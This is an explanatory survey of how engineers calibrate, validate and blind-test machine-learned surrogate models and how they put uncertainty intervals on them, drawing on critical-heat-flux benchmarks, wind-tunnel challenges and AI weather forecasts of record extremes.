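Kennedy and O'Hagan treat δ as an unknown function and give it its own Gaussian process. For the simple machine, this makes predictions accurate inside the tested range, and they improve with more data. At an effort of 6, outside that range, the interval is wide enough to be acceptable, but more data from the tested range do not improve it. Further out, the method fails because the Gaussian process for δ returns to its assumed mean of zero, so the central prediction is the solver's again. At an effort of 20, the real machine delivers 6.5, while a solver with β near 0.57 predicts about 11.

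The data cannot separate β from δ. For any β, some δ makes βx + δ match reality perfectly within the tested range. If β is 0.5, δ is whatever remains after subtracting 0.5x from the true values. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, and even unlimited data would not resolve it.

Knowledge about friction can constrain δ, the discrepancy between the model and reality. O'Hagan required δ to be zero and flat at zero effort, and decreasing at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan report that they recovered the true parameter only with such realistic assumptions about δ. To extrapolate, the analyst also needs to know how δ behaves outside the tested range, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

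In *Physical Parameter Calibration*, Li and Xiong (2022) make this requirement precise. Their method splits the mismatch into a part that remains at the true parameter values and a part caused by using wrong ones. They prove that the data can determine the parameters if the analyst fixes the average of the first part in advance. The default average is zero, which would be wrong for the simple machine because friction only lowers its output. The analyst can instead choose another value or apply the condition only where the solver should be nearly right, such as at low effort.

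Li and Xiong (2026) present a more flexible version in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*. It predicted how mirrors for chip-making machines respond to temperatures far above those in the training data, and was much more accurate than existing calibration methods. This is encouraging, but engineers must still supply the average discrepancy, and one industrial case is not enough to tell how often they would get it right.

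### Putting intervals on a neural network

An ordinary neural network outputs a number without an uncertainty interval, so developers have to add one. Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025) describe the main methods in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*.

To build a deep ensemble, a developer trains several networks of the same design from different random starting weights. Each network outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the developer averages the resulting distributions. The combined variance is the average of the networks' predicted variances plus the variance of their means. If five networks all output a standard deviation of 1 but have means of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, the combined variance is 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, and the standard deviation is about 1.2. The extra 0.4 is supposed to represent what the networks have not learned.

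An ensemble's variance is a useful estimate of uncertainty only if the networks disagree where they are wrong, and ordinary training does not ensure that. Trivedi and Nord (2025) complain in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification* that physicists often report an ensemble's variance as its uncertainty when nobody has shown that it gives the right coverage or has a sound Bayesian meaning.

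A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. The developer chooses a starting distribution, updates it with the training data, draws many sets of weights from the result, and runs the network with each set. The spread of the outputs gives the interval. The exact update is too hard to compute, so developers use approximations. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation. It randomly switches off some of the network's neurons for each prediction and measures how much the outputs vary.

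Uncertainty estimates from a Bayesian neural network assume that the prior distribution over its weights was sensible and that the approximation to the posterior is good. Far from the data, the estimates depend heavily on the prior, as they do for a Gaussian process, but the network's prior is harder to check. An engineer may have an opinion about how quickly ice velocity varies with friction, but hardly anyone has one about how thousands of network weights should be distributed.

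Conformal prediction needs no assumption about the network. In its simplest form, split conformal prediction, it has four steps:

1. Set aside n cases with known answers that played no part in training.
2. Run the surrogate on them and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors. For 95 percent coverage, take the one at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases, this is the 95th smallest.
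4. Add and subtract that error from every new prediction.

Suppose the new case is exchangeable with the 99 others, which means shuffling all 100 cases would not change any probabilities. Its error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95 percent chance of being no larger than the 95th error on the list. The argument holds for any network, although a very inaccurate one would get wide intervals. Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification* that the method adjusts the intervals and leaves the model unchanged.

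The simplest version gives every prediction an interval of the same width. A refined version uses a second model to predict the size of the error and scales the interval accordingly. Both versions guarantee 95 percent coverage on average over all cases, so their intervals could nearly always contain the true value in easy cases but do so much less often in hard ones.

The guarantee no longer holds when the new cases differ from the ones set aside. Suppose that 90 of the 99 cases are mild, with errors up to 1, and 9 are severe, with errors between 2 and 4. For 90 percent coverage, the method takes the 90th smallest error, which is 1. If half the cases in the application are severe, the intervals will cover the mild cases and miss the severe ones, so coverage will be about 50 percent. An optimiser that picks the best-looking candidate from a long list also breaks exchangeability, even inside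 the training regime.

Weighted conformal prediction partly corrects this problem. It weights each case by how common its conditions are in the application relative to the cases set aside. In the example, each severe case counts ten times as much as a mild one, and the interval widens to include nearly all of the severe errors. This restores the coverage if the weights are right and the surrogate's errors under given conditions are the same as before. But the method can only reweight observed errors, so if the application includes conditions that none of the 99 cases resemble, the only valid interval is infinitely wide.

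### How often the intervals hold

Some of these methods work well inside the training regime. Wu and colleagues tested them on 1,000 artificial data points whose true intervals they knew. Dropout, a Gaussian process and split conformal prediction gave intervals of nearly constant width, although the true width varied. Deep ensembles and one scaled conformal method came closest to the true intervals.

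Nguyen and colleagues at Los Alamos tested the same kinds of method in less familiar conditions and compared them with their own method, GeoQ, which estimates the error for each new case separately. GeoQ looks up the surrogate's known error at the nearest training point or points and adds a correction for distance. To learn the correction, the researchers leave out whole clusters of training data, retrain the surrogate, and record how much the error grows in the gap. They aim for a correction large enough in 95 percent of cases. GeoQ also marks a case as "safe" if its position relative to the training data resembles the positions in this leave-out exercise.

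The table shows the share of errors that fell within the stated limits. The target was 95 percent.

| Test | Dropout | Deep ensemble | Split conformal | Gaussian process | GeoQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve with one input, half the test points outside the training interval | 15% | 49% | 49% | 100% | 80% |
| Chaotic equation, long runs | 71% | 72% | 84% | 72% | 87% |
| Weather, the 10 days after the training period | 68% | 68% | 92% | not tested | 90% |
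| Shock wave mixing two gases, unfamiliar starting conditions | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99% | not tested | 100% |

The first row gives the clearest comparison between points inside and outside the training interval. If the conformal intervals covered 95 percent of the points inside, as designed, they covered only about 3 percent of those outside. The ensemble's overall coverage was almost the same, but its stated uncertainty closely followed the actual error, with a correlation of 0.98. It became less certain where its errors were larger, but not by nearly enough. The spread of an ensemble is therefore useful as a warning that something is wrong, but it is a poor estimate of the size of the error.

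The Gaussian process covered everything in the first row because its kernel assumes a smooth function and the curve is very smooth. It was also far more accurate than the networks on this curve. On the chaotic equation, its coverage fell to 72 percent.

The high figures in the last row are easy to achieve, because Nguyen and colleagues count coverage point by point across the image, and the surrogate's error is close to zero at most points. Nearly any interval covers an error that small. The errors that matter are concentrated along the boundary between the gases, where coverage could be poor even when the overall figure is high.

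GeoQ's "safe" label seems to be more useful than its overall coverage. In the first test, it marked 58 percent of the points as safe and covered all of them. Only half of the points were inside the training interval, so some of the safe ones must have been outside it. Coverage for the remaining 42 percent works out to about 53 percent, so users have good reason to heed the label. On the weather data, however, it marked every case as safe, and coverage was only 90 percent.

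GeoQ relies on an assumption too, namely that error grows beyond the real edge of the data as it did in the artificial gaps. Coverage can depend heavily on the choice of gaps. For the chaotic equation, dividing the training data into two clusters instead of five reduced coverage from 87 to 55 percent. The clearest evidence about error outside the training data comes from a single curve with one input, so the exact percentages probably won't carry over to other problems.

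None of these intervals account for model discrepancy, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge for GeoQ. Trivedi and Nord call it "construct drift" when someone computes an uncertainty for one thing and uses it to support a claim about another. An example is training a surrogate on solver runs and presenting its conformal interval as a statement about a real glacier or reactor.

### What physics has to add

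Engineers can supply some of the missing information by building a known formula into the model. In *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) do this for critical heat flux, the point at which a boiling surface suddenly becomes much worse at shedding heat. They use an established formula for the first estimate and a network to predict only the formula's error. They cite an earlier study in which a plain network with nine training points had an error of 48 percent, while two such hybrids stayed below 6.4 percent.

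Most of that accuracy probably came from the formulas, which on their own had average errors of about 7 percent in Furlong and colleagues' data. The comparison also tested performance with scarce data, not extrapolation. The formulas have limits too, and Furlong and colleagues removed all measurements outside the range in which both are valid. Cazzola and colleagues report a root-mean-square error of 66 percent for one of the two, the Biasi correlation, on the full benchmark collection. The error measures and the data differ, but an engineering formula can clearly have something like a training regime.

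Physics can also show that a case is closer to the training data than it looks. Suppose a surrogate predicts friction in long, smooth pipes, and its training data cover water flowing at 1 to 2 metres per second in pipes 5 to 10 centimetres wide. Water flowing at 0.5 metres per second in a 20-centimetre pipe is outside both ranges. But the friction factor in such pipes depends only on the Reynolds number, which is proportional to speed times width. The training data cover Reynolds numbers from about 50,000 to 200,000, and the new case is at about 100,000. A surrogate that takes the Reynolds number as its input therefore only has to interpolate.

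When a case is outside the training data, knowledge about the shape of the response can give limits that the data alone cannot. Suppose the analyst has accurately measured the simple machine's output up to an effort of 4, where it is 2.17. If more effort never reduces the output, the output at an effort of 6 must be at least 2.17. If friction keeps the output per unit of effort from ever rising, it can be at most 2.17 × 6/4, or 3.25. The range from 2.17 to 3.25 is wide, but it contains the true value of 3.00, which the interval from 91 measurements did not.

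These limits are guaranteed only if both statements about the machine are true. If the machine jams at an effort of 5, the lower limit is wrong, and measurements below 4 might not reveal this, however many the analyst takes. The analyst would have to know how the machine is built or test it at higher effort.

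## Comparing predictions with experiments, including blind tests

A measurement at an effort of 5 would show whether the simple machine jams there. Most experiments are less conclusive, because predictions and measurements nearly always differ a little, and the difference has several possible causes. Engineers want to know how much of the difference comes from the model.

### How much of the difference comes from the model

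For fluid flow and heat transfer, the standard method is VVUQ 20, published by ASME. It deals with one quantity at one tested condition. If S is the simulated value and D the measured one, the comparison error is

$$E = S - D$$

S includes the model's own error, an error from imperfect inputs and a numerical error. D includes a measurement error. The unknown true value cancels, which leaves

$$E = \delta_{\text{model}} + (\delta_{\text{input}} + \delta_{\text{num}} - \delta_D)$$

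Nobody knows the three errors in brackets, but engineers can estimate how large each is likely to be. Grid refinement, for example, gives an estimate for the numerical error. If the three are independent, their combined size is the validation uncertainty:

$$u_{\text{val}} = \sqrt{u_{\text{num}}^2 + u_{\text{input}}^2 + u_D^2}$$

The model error then probably lies within E ± u_val.

Suppose a solver predicts 105, the measured value is 100, and the numerical, input and measurement uncertainties are 2, 3 and 4, each given as one standard deviation. The difference E is 5 and the combined uncertainty u_val is √29, or about 5.4, so the model error is probably between −0.4 and 10.4. If the errors are normally distributed, the probability is about two in three. For a 95 percent range, the engineer would double u_val and get about −6 to 16. The engineer can't tell from this experiment whether the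 model is nearly perfect or badly off.

Now suppose the 105 came from a surrogate that typically differs from its solver by 6. This fourth term raises u_val to √65, or about 8.1. Better instruments would no longer help much, since halving the measurement uncertainty would only reduce u_val to 7.3.

This calculation estimates the error in the solver's equations. An engineer who only cares about the surrogate can treat the surrogate as the model. Its error is then part of δ_model, and u_val goes back to 5.4. That is simpler but hides any cancellation between the surrogate's error and the solver's.

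*On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* (Eça, Dowding and Roache, 2020) explains that validation under the standard only estimates a model's accuracy and does not pass or fail the model. A rule that passed a model whenever E was smaller than u_val would also make it easier to pass with poor evidence. If E were 7 for both, the solver would fail with a u_val of 5.4, while the surrogate would pass with 8.1.

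The square-root formula depends on the errors being independent. ASME's *VVUQ Intro Module* (2026) uses it to combine uncertainties in an example where a model predicts that a projectile will land at 86.6 metres and it lands at 80.3. It notes in a footnote that the method assumes approximate independence and that mixing errors with uncertainties is typical but not strictly correct. Surrogates make this problem worse because they may be wrong in the same direction every time outside their training regime, and the formula would treat that bias as random scatter.

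### From tested to untested conditions

The estimate of model error applies only at the conditions tested in experiments. If there are several such conditions, engineers can fit a trend to the errors and extrapolate it to the conditions of the application. But the trend is itself a small surrogate, and extrapolating it requires the same kind of assumptions as extrapolating any other surrogate.

When a model will be used outside the test, it helps to separate errors that will carry over from those that won't. Sandia National Laboratories calls uncertainties that belong to the model "traveling" and distinguishes them from those that belong to a particular test. A missing friction term would affect later uses of the model, while a badly calibrated thermometer affects only the test, although it may have hidden some of the model's error there.

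Engineers also test predictions against a hierarchy of experiments, from components up to the whole system, as ASME's *VVUQ Intro Module Part 3 Validation* (2025) describes. In *The BeVERLI Hill Experiments for Smooth-Body Turbulent Flow Separation*, Roy, Lowe and colleagues explain that experiments at the lowest level involve only one or two physical phenomena, and experimenters measure nearly all the starting and boundary conditions. At the system level, they know much less about those conditions, so it is harder to tell what caused a mismatch between prediction and experiment. A model that predicts the components well may also fail on the whole system, because the components may interact.

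Many systems are too big or too dangerous to test at full size, and a smaller version may behave differently. For example, to reproduce a ship's waves with a 1:25 scale model, engineers have to keep speed squared divided by length the same, so they tow the model at a fifth of the ship's speed. But friction depends on the Reynolds number, which is 125 times too small in the same water because both speed and length are reduced. Since the model can't match both the waves and the friction, naval engineers match the waves and calculate the friction separately.

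Working out such mismatches is called scaling analysis. ASME's standard for it in nuclear power, VVUQ 30.1, covers how a test facility's behaviour differs from the real system's. Scaling analysis also matters for surrogates, because a surrogate fitted to data from a small facility will reproduce that facility's distortions.

Even within the tested range, a model that performs well overall can perform badly in one region. Kaizer (2015) demonstrated this for models of critical heat flux, the heat flux that fuel rods in a reactor must stay below. These models usually rest on the assumption that their errors behave the same way throughout the application domain. Kaizer built into one model a region where it was nonconservative, meaning it erred on the unsafe side. The usual assessment methods did not find this region, but a new method that looked at several inputs together did.

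Suppose, for example, that a model's errors average zero in 980 of 1,000 tests, but its predictions are 20 percent too high in the other 20, all of which combine low flow with high pressure. The average error across all 1,000 tests is only 0.4 percent. A plot of the errors against flow alone would mix the bad cases with many good ones at low flow, and a plot against pressure alone would do the same at high pressure.

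### The critical-heat-flux benchmark

Critical heat flux is also the subject of a large blind test of machine-learned models, organised by the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2024) sets out the task. Above the critical heat flux, a fuel rod can get hot enough to fail. The physics is poorly understood, so engineers rely on formulas and tables fitted to measurements. The surrogates in this benchmark are also fitted to measurements, so predictions outside their training regime are also outside the conditions tested by experiment.

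Participants received 24,579 measurements from 59 sources, collected over 60 years, all for water flowing through vertical, evenly heated tubes. They trained their models on these data, then predicted the critical heat flux for 560 further experiments without seeing the measured values. The inputs were the tube's diameter and heated length, the pressure, the steam quality (roughly the share of the flow that is steam) and the mass flux (the kilograms of water passing through each square metre of the tube's cross-section per second).

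About 250 of the blind points were outside the training range. Of these, 219 had tubes wider than the training maximum of 16 millimetres, up to 37.5 millimetres. In 34, the mass flux was above 8,000, up to 18,580, compared with a training maximum of 7,694. The organisers also used the convex hull of the training data to identify which of the remaining points required only interpolation.

In *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing*, Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues (2025) presented results for 48 models from 31 institutions. They compared the models with a 2006 lookup table that engineers had built from the same 24,579 measurements. Their list has 32 neural networks, 15 tree-based models and one Gaussian process, although a summary slide lists 30 neural networks and 17 tree-based models. A tree-based model sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions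 about the inputs and predicts a typical value for each group.

| Data | Lowest errors, compared with the lookup table | Differences between model types |
|---|---|---|
| Public measurements | Up to 3 to 5 times lower | Tree-based models generally did better |
| Blind, inside the training range | Up to 2 to 3 times lower | Most models held up well, tree-based ones especially |
| Blind, tubes wider than 16 mm | Up to 2 times lower | Much larger errors than on the public data, especially for neural networks |
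| Blind, mass flux above 8,000 | No comparison possible | Much larger errors than on the public data, with tree-based models apparently less affected |

Larger models did better inside the training range, but accuracy still fell significantly outside it. Le Corre and colleagues conclude that some models can extrapolate reasonably well.

Tree-based models may have done better outside the training range because their predictions stay constant there. An ordinary tree has no split that separates a 30-millimetre tube from a 16-millimetre one, because the wider tube was not in its training data. If the other inputs are the same, it predicts the same value for both. A neural network may instead continue the slope it learned near the edge of the range. A constant prediction is reasonable if the critical heat flux changes little in wider tubes, but not for a quantity that keeps growing, so this result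 is weak evidence for using trees on other problems.

The "up to" figures also describe the best of 48 models, not a typical one. The best score among so many models is partly luck, particularly at high mass flux, where there are only 34 data points.

Le Corre and colleagues added ten artificial series of inputs, each varying one input while the others stayed fixed. Most models showed no obvious overfitting. Their predictions mostly behaved consistently where there were data but spread widely where there were none, even inside the overall training range. A single developer with a single model would not have seen this spread. As with a deep ensemble, the spread is only a warning that the predictions may be unreliable.

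The organisers also set an optional task, similar to a scaling analysis, which was to replace the raw inputs with fewer, physically meaningful combinations. Most participants skipped it, and one team that used dimensionless numbers reported "limited success". This is a little disappointing, since the right combination could turn some extrapolation into interpolation, as it does for friction in pipes.

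These conclusions are preliminary. OECD NEA (2024) expected to approve the final report on this first phase by mid-2025 and a report on a second phase by mid-2026. OECD NEA's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* now lists the first report for the end of 2026. The second phase has no results yet, because teams have until September 2027 to submit their first predictions. It will cover uncertainty estimates and more complicated shapes, first ring-shaped channels and unevenly heated tubes, then bundles of rods like those in a reactor.

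In *Aggregation of Published Non-Uniform Axial Power Data*, Bourisaw, McCants and colleagues (2025) assembled 651 measurements from evenly heated tubes and 888 from unevenly heated ones. In an early test, a network trained on the evenly heated cases predicted held-out cases of the same kind fairly well, but its accuracy fell significantly on the unevenly heated ones. Its inputs did not include how the heat was distributed along the tube, so it could not distinguish the two kinds of case. The lookup table's error also rose, from about 20 percent to 36 percent, even with a correction for uneven heating. Bourisaw and colleagues ran these tests before they corrected and standardised the data, so the exact figures may change.

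### From single tubes to rod bundles

In reactor fuel bundles, unlike in single tubes, water mixes between neighbouring channels and flows past the grids that hold the rods in place. Furlong, Salko and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles*, applied models trained only on tubes to eight experiments on a bundle of 25 rods. The best model corrected the lookup table with a neural network. Its errors averaged 6.4 percent ignoring their signs, and 1.3 percent when overestimates and underestimates were allowed to cancel. In six of the eight cases it predicted too high a critical heat flux, which is the unsafe direction.

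A much larger test gave less favorable results. In *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models*, Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues (2026) tested six learned models on 4,863 bundle experiments from a collection published in 1982. The "local" models used channel width, pressure, mass flux and steam quality at the point of interest, and the "semilocal" models also used the heated length. The hybrid models corrected either the lookup table or an older formula, the Bowring correlation.

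| Model | Median error on held-out tubes | Median error on rod bundles |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table alone | 11.9% | 23.5% |
| Bowring correlation alone | 32.5% | 36.9% |
| Local, network only | 7.6% | 20.2% |
| Local, Bowring hybrid | 7.7% | 28.7% |
| Local, lookup-table hybrid | 6.9% | 15.5% |
| Semilocal, network only | 5.4% | 18.3% |
| Semilocal, Bowring hybrid | 5.5% | 20.6% |
| Semilocal, lookup-table hybrid | 5.1% | 21.8% |

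The tube figures for the learned models are averages over 20 training runs, while the bundle figures come from one trained copy of each.

A developer who chose among the six learned models by their test scores on held-out tubes would have picked the one that ranked fifth on bundles. The most accurate model on bundles had ranked fourth on tubes. Still, five of the six had a lower median error on bundles than both the lookup table and the W-3 correlation, a formula made for rod bundles, which had a median error of 24.5 percent.

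The bundles were far from the training data. Only 67 percent of the cases were inside the training range for every input, and 49 percent were inside the convex hull for the local models. The median distance from a bundle case to the nearest tube measurement was about 29 times the median spacing between tube measurements. Channel width, which accounted for about half of the squared distance, also had a different meaning in the bundles. In the training data it is the diameter of a real tube, but in a bundle it is an equivalent diameter that engineers calculate for the irregular gap between rods. Distance measures cannot detect this change, because the diameter of a 12-millimetre tube and a 12-millimetre equivalent diameter have the same value.

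Some of the error came from outside the learned models. Nobody had measured the local conditions inside the bundles, so Furlong and colleagues calculated them with a solver called CTF. All the methods received the same calculated conditions, and the lookup table's error also roughly doubled from tubes to bundles. In one example, changing one coefficient for how strongly water mixes between channels altered the calculated safety margin by more than 45 percent.

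The 1982 report recommends a value for this coefficient, but its analysts chose that value to make their own critical heat flux formula fit the measurements. Using it could have given some of the methods an unfair advantage, so Furlong and colleagues instead took a formula from separate mixing experiments. This was a careful choice, but the bundle measurements were already public, so the comparison was not blind.

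### Predicting the flow over a hill

Virginia Tech and NASA ran a blind challenge on turbulent air flowing over a smooth hill about 19 centimetres high in a wind tunnel. The air separates from the surface on the far side of the hill. Because there is no sharp edge to fix where this happens, the location depends on details of the turbulence. Solvers usually use a turbulence model, a set of simplified equations for the average effect of the eddies, instead of calculating every eddy.

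Virginia Tech's *VT-NASA CFD Turbulence Model Validation Challenge* specifies two wind speeds, about 21 and 55 metres per second. The organisers gave participants the shape of the hill and wind tunnel, computational grids and boundary conditions, but withheld the measured pressures, friction and velocities until a conference in the summer of 2024. Roy and colleagues report that nine organisations submitted 40 sets of predictions made with six flow solvers. Variants of the Spalart–Allmaras turbulence model were used for 25 of the sets, and other established methods for the rest. The challenge therefore provides little evidence about machine-learned turbulence models, but it shows how hard it is to run a fair blind test.

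The experiment's pressure measurements needed correcting because a slight misalignment in the tunnel wall disturbed the air near the sensors that provided the reference pressure. Every pressure comparison depends on that reference, so the flaw would have made all the predictions look wrong by a similar amount. The organisers estimated the bias from measurements and simulations of the empty tunnel and removed it. This was probably the best option, but the corrected measurements now depend slightly on a simulation. The real hill also differed from its design, with a step of up to 2 millimetres where its base met the tunnel wall.

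Roy and colleagues measured friction on the hill in two ways, with a thin film of oil and with lasers, to catch measurement errors. The results agreed very well where they overlapped. The submitted friction predictions varied widely. Roy and colleagues suspect several causes, including differences between turbulence models, calculations that participants stopped too early, trouble matching the reference pressure, and solvers that treated air as incompressible. A blind comparison measures only a submission's total error, so separating these causes requires the verification work described earlier.

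The hill was also tested at a different angle, which was not part of the challenge and made it symmetric to the oncoming wind. In the experiment at higher speeds, its wake consistently leaned to one side. In simulations with an ideal hill and perfectly even wind, the wake could lean to either side, and sometimes changing the grid was enough to switch it. A single such simulation submitted to a blind test could have matched the measurements by luck.

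### What blind tests add

*Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* (2025) makes the usual argument that held-out data are an appropriate measure of how well a model generalises to new data, because the model never sees them in training. This is right if the new data resemble the old. But when developers split a collection at random, they usually put measurements from the same laboratory, and even the same series of experiments, in both the training and test sets. A model can then do well partly by learning the quirks of a particular test rig. The blind points in the NEA benchmark came from four separate datasets, so good results on them are less likely to reflect such quirks.

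Test cases can also duplicate training data. Bourisaw and colleagues found that 187 of their 651 evenly heated cases did or might overlap with the NEA benchmark's public database. Anyone who trained on that database and tested on all 651 cases could have been testing partly on the training data. They provide a set of 464 cases without the suspected overlaps.

Holding out data also doesn't prevent developers from making choices after seeing the answers. Suppose a team builds ten equally good versions of a model, and chance moves each test score up or down with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of the ten will look about 1.5 points better than it really is, on average. This can happen without any cheating if the team tries several settings and reports the one that worked. Developers could, for example, adjust the mixing coefficient for rod bundles until the predictions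 fit. In a blind test, they must fix all such choices before they see the measurements.

Blind tests also make failures harder to hide. McGreivy and Hakim found very few negative results in the literature on fluid surrogates. The NEA organisers scored every model they received, including some whose predictions stayed strangely constant when pressure or flow changed. However, a team with a poor model might well decide not to enter.

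A blind test does not necessarily test extrapolation. More than half of the NEA's blind points were inside the ranges of the training data, so the good results there support only interpolation. The large rod-bundle test used unfamiliar conditions, but its answers were published. The strongest evidence about extrapolation would come from blind tests under unfamiliar conditions, and the NEA benchmark has only about 250 such points. They cover wider tubes and faster flow, but no new shapes.

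Blind tests are rare, probably mainly because they take so much time and work. Someone has to make good measurements and then keep them secret while others prepare their predictions. The hill experiments took five years. The NEA introduced its benchmark in December 2022, collected predictions in August 2024 and planned to publish the full report more than two years after that. OECD NEA's *Conditions for Release, Rules and Restrictions Applying to the CHF Benchmark Exercises* (2023) forbids participants to pass on the material and requires them to tell the organisers before they publish results based on it.

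A blind dataset also works only once, because developers can tune their models to the answers after the organisers release them. The next round then needs new measurements. One alternative is to record a forecast before an experiment, as Livermore physicists did for fusion ignition, but this requires an experiment that would be funded anyway.

The NEA will face this problem when its second phase reaches rod bundles. The largest collection on its list dates from 1982, and Furlong and colleagues have already used it. In their 2025 plans, Le Corre and colleagues mention additional blind data only as a possibility.

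## The record of fast models in weather and climate

Weather forecasts can be tested blind without anyone keeping measurements secret, because forecasters publish them before the measurements exist. A forecast of tomorrow's temperature can be checked against weather station readings a day later. Learned models now make such forecasts every day alongside physics-based ones, so weather probably has a larger record than any other field of surrogate predictions made before the outcome was known.

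### What the forecasting centres run

Most machine-learning weather models are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by combining observations with a physics-based model. A network learns to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its state at a given moment. It can inherit errors from both the observations and the physics-based model.

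ECMWF has run a learned model called AIFS since February 2025. In July 2025 it added an ensemble version, which produces many forecasts to show the range of possible weather. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that both beat their physics-based counterparts on most measures, typically with errors 5 to 15 percent smaller. The exceptions include temperature forecasts high in the atmosphere, which ECMWF's *Newsletter #185* reports are worse.

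The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) followed in December 2025. According to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), its learned ensemble gives useful forecasts 18 to 24 hours further ahead than its physics-based one. NOAA also pools the two, and the pooled ensemble beats both. The physics-based forecasts evidently still add information, although pooling also helps because independent errors partly cancel.

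AIFS starts each forecast from an "analysis", an estimate of the current weather that ECMWF's physics-based system makes from observations. When ECMWF upgraded that system in May 2026, the new treatment of snow, sea ice and the ocean changed the analysis, so AIFS had to start from inputs unlike those it had been trained on. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how they prepared for this by adding five months of data from the new system to the last stage of training.

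The retrained model did better on the new inputs than the old model would have, but its errors for Arctic surface temperature were still up to 30 percent larger than the old model's had been on the old inputs. Part of that increase may come from how the errors were measured, since Chantry and colleagues scored each version against its own analysis, and the losses in accuracy were less evident against observations.

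### Storms stronger than any in training

In the 2025 hurricane season, learned models from Google DeepMind and ECMWF both predicted storm tracks more accurately than the official US forecast, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). But ECMWF's model predicted storm intensity no better than a "no-skill" baseline.

Tropical cyclone tracks depend mostly on large-scale winds, which are rarely unusual, so forecasting them is usually a weak test of extrapolation. Sudden turns are one exception. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the learned model Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on typhoon tracks overall but did worse on these rare turns.

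Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested extrapolation to stronger storms directly, by hiding the strong ones from the model. They trained 25 copies of Nvidia's FourCastNet, five on each of these versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015:

- the full data
- the data without any moment when sea-level pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly removes cyclones of Category 3 and above (the lower the pressure, the stronger the storm)
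- a control that lost just as much data, a quarter of the total, but kept all the strong cyclones
- two versions without strong cyclones in only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic

The test cases were 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5 by ERA5's standards. The copies trained on the full data and the control data predicted the strengthening fairly well but made the storms somewhat too weak. Forecasts from the copies that had seen no strong cyclones hardly went below 980 hectopascals. When Sun and colleagues started these copies from a storm stronger than any in their training data, the copies forecast that it would weaken. This error is especially serious for a forecaster because the output looks like an ordinary forecast of a moderate storm.

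The problem did not show up in average scores, because all three groups of copies were about equally accurate on global weather, tropical weather and weak cyclones.

The copies trained without strong cyclones from only one ocean did much better there than the copies trained without any strong cyclones. In the western Pacific, they matched the fully trained copies on 3 of 13 storms. FourCastNet had apparently learned something about strong cyclones that carries over from one ocean to another. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics did not help in the same way. They were still in the training data, with pressures just as low, but they get their energy from a different process. Performance seems to depend on whether the training data contain the same kind of event, wherever it happened.

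### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for real weather events that broke records. They divided the land into grid cells a quarter of a degree wide and found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind between 1979 and 2017 for each cell and calendar month. In 2020, ERA5 contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records that broke these earlier extremes.

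One study compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, HRES. Over all weather in 2020, the learned models were mostly more accurate. For record-breaking weather, however, HRES had smaller errors at nearly every lead time, as it did in 2018. The learned models also predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts were capped near the previous maximum.

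A local record is an easier test than the one Sun and colleagues set, because a March temperature that is unprecedented in London may be common there in June, or in Madrid in March. The counts also overstate the evidence, because one heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about heat with newer models. It tested two learned ensembles from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if the record occurred and 0 if it did not.

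| Ensemble | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics-based | 39–45% | baseline |
| The same, with a statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

As the second row shows, a simple correction fitted to two earlier years of forecasts removed most of the physics-based ensemble's missed records. So much of that ensemble's error came from a bias and too narrow a spread, which weather services routinely correct. Even after this correction, the learned ensembles gave better probabilities.

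The result also depends on which dataset is treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analysis, which had 795,818 heat records in 2022. ERA5 had 622,799, and only 317,268 were in both. Measured against ERA5, the learned ensembles lost most of their advantage and sometimes did worse than the physics-based one. Measured against weather stations, on which neither learned model was directly trained, they did better than the physics-based ensemble again, but by less than against the operational analysis. About half of the station records were hotter than every forecast from the learned ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the physics-based ensemble.

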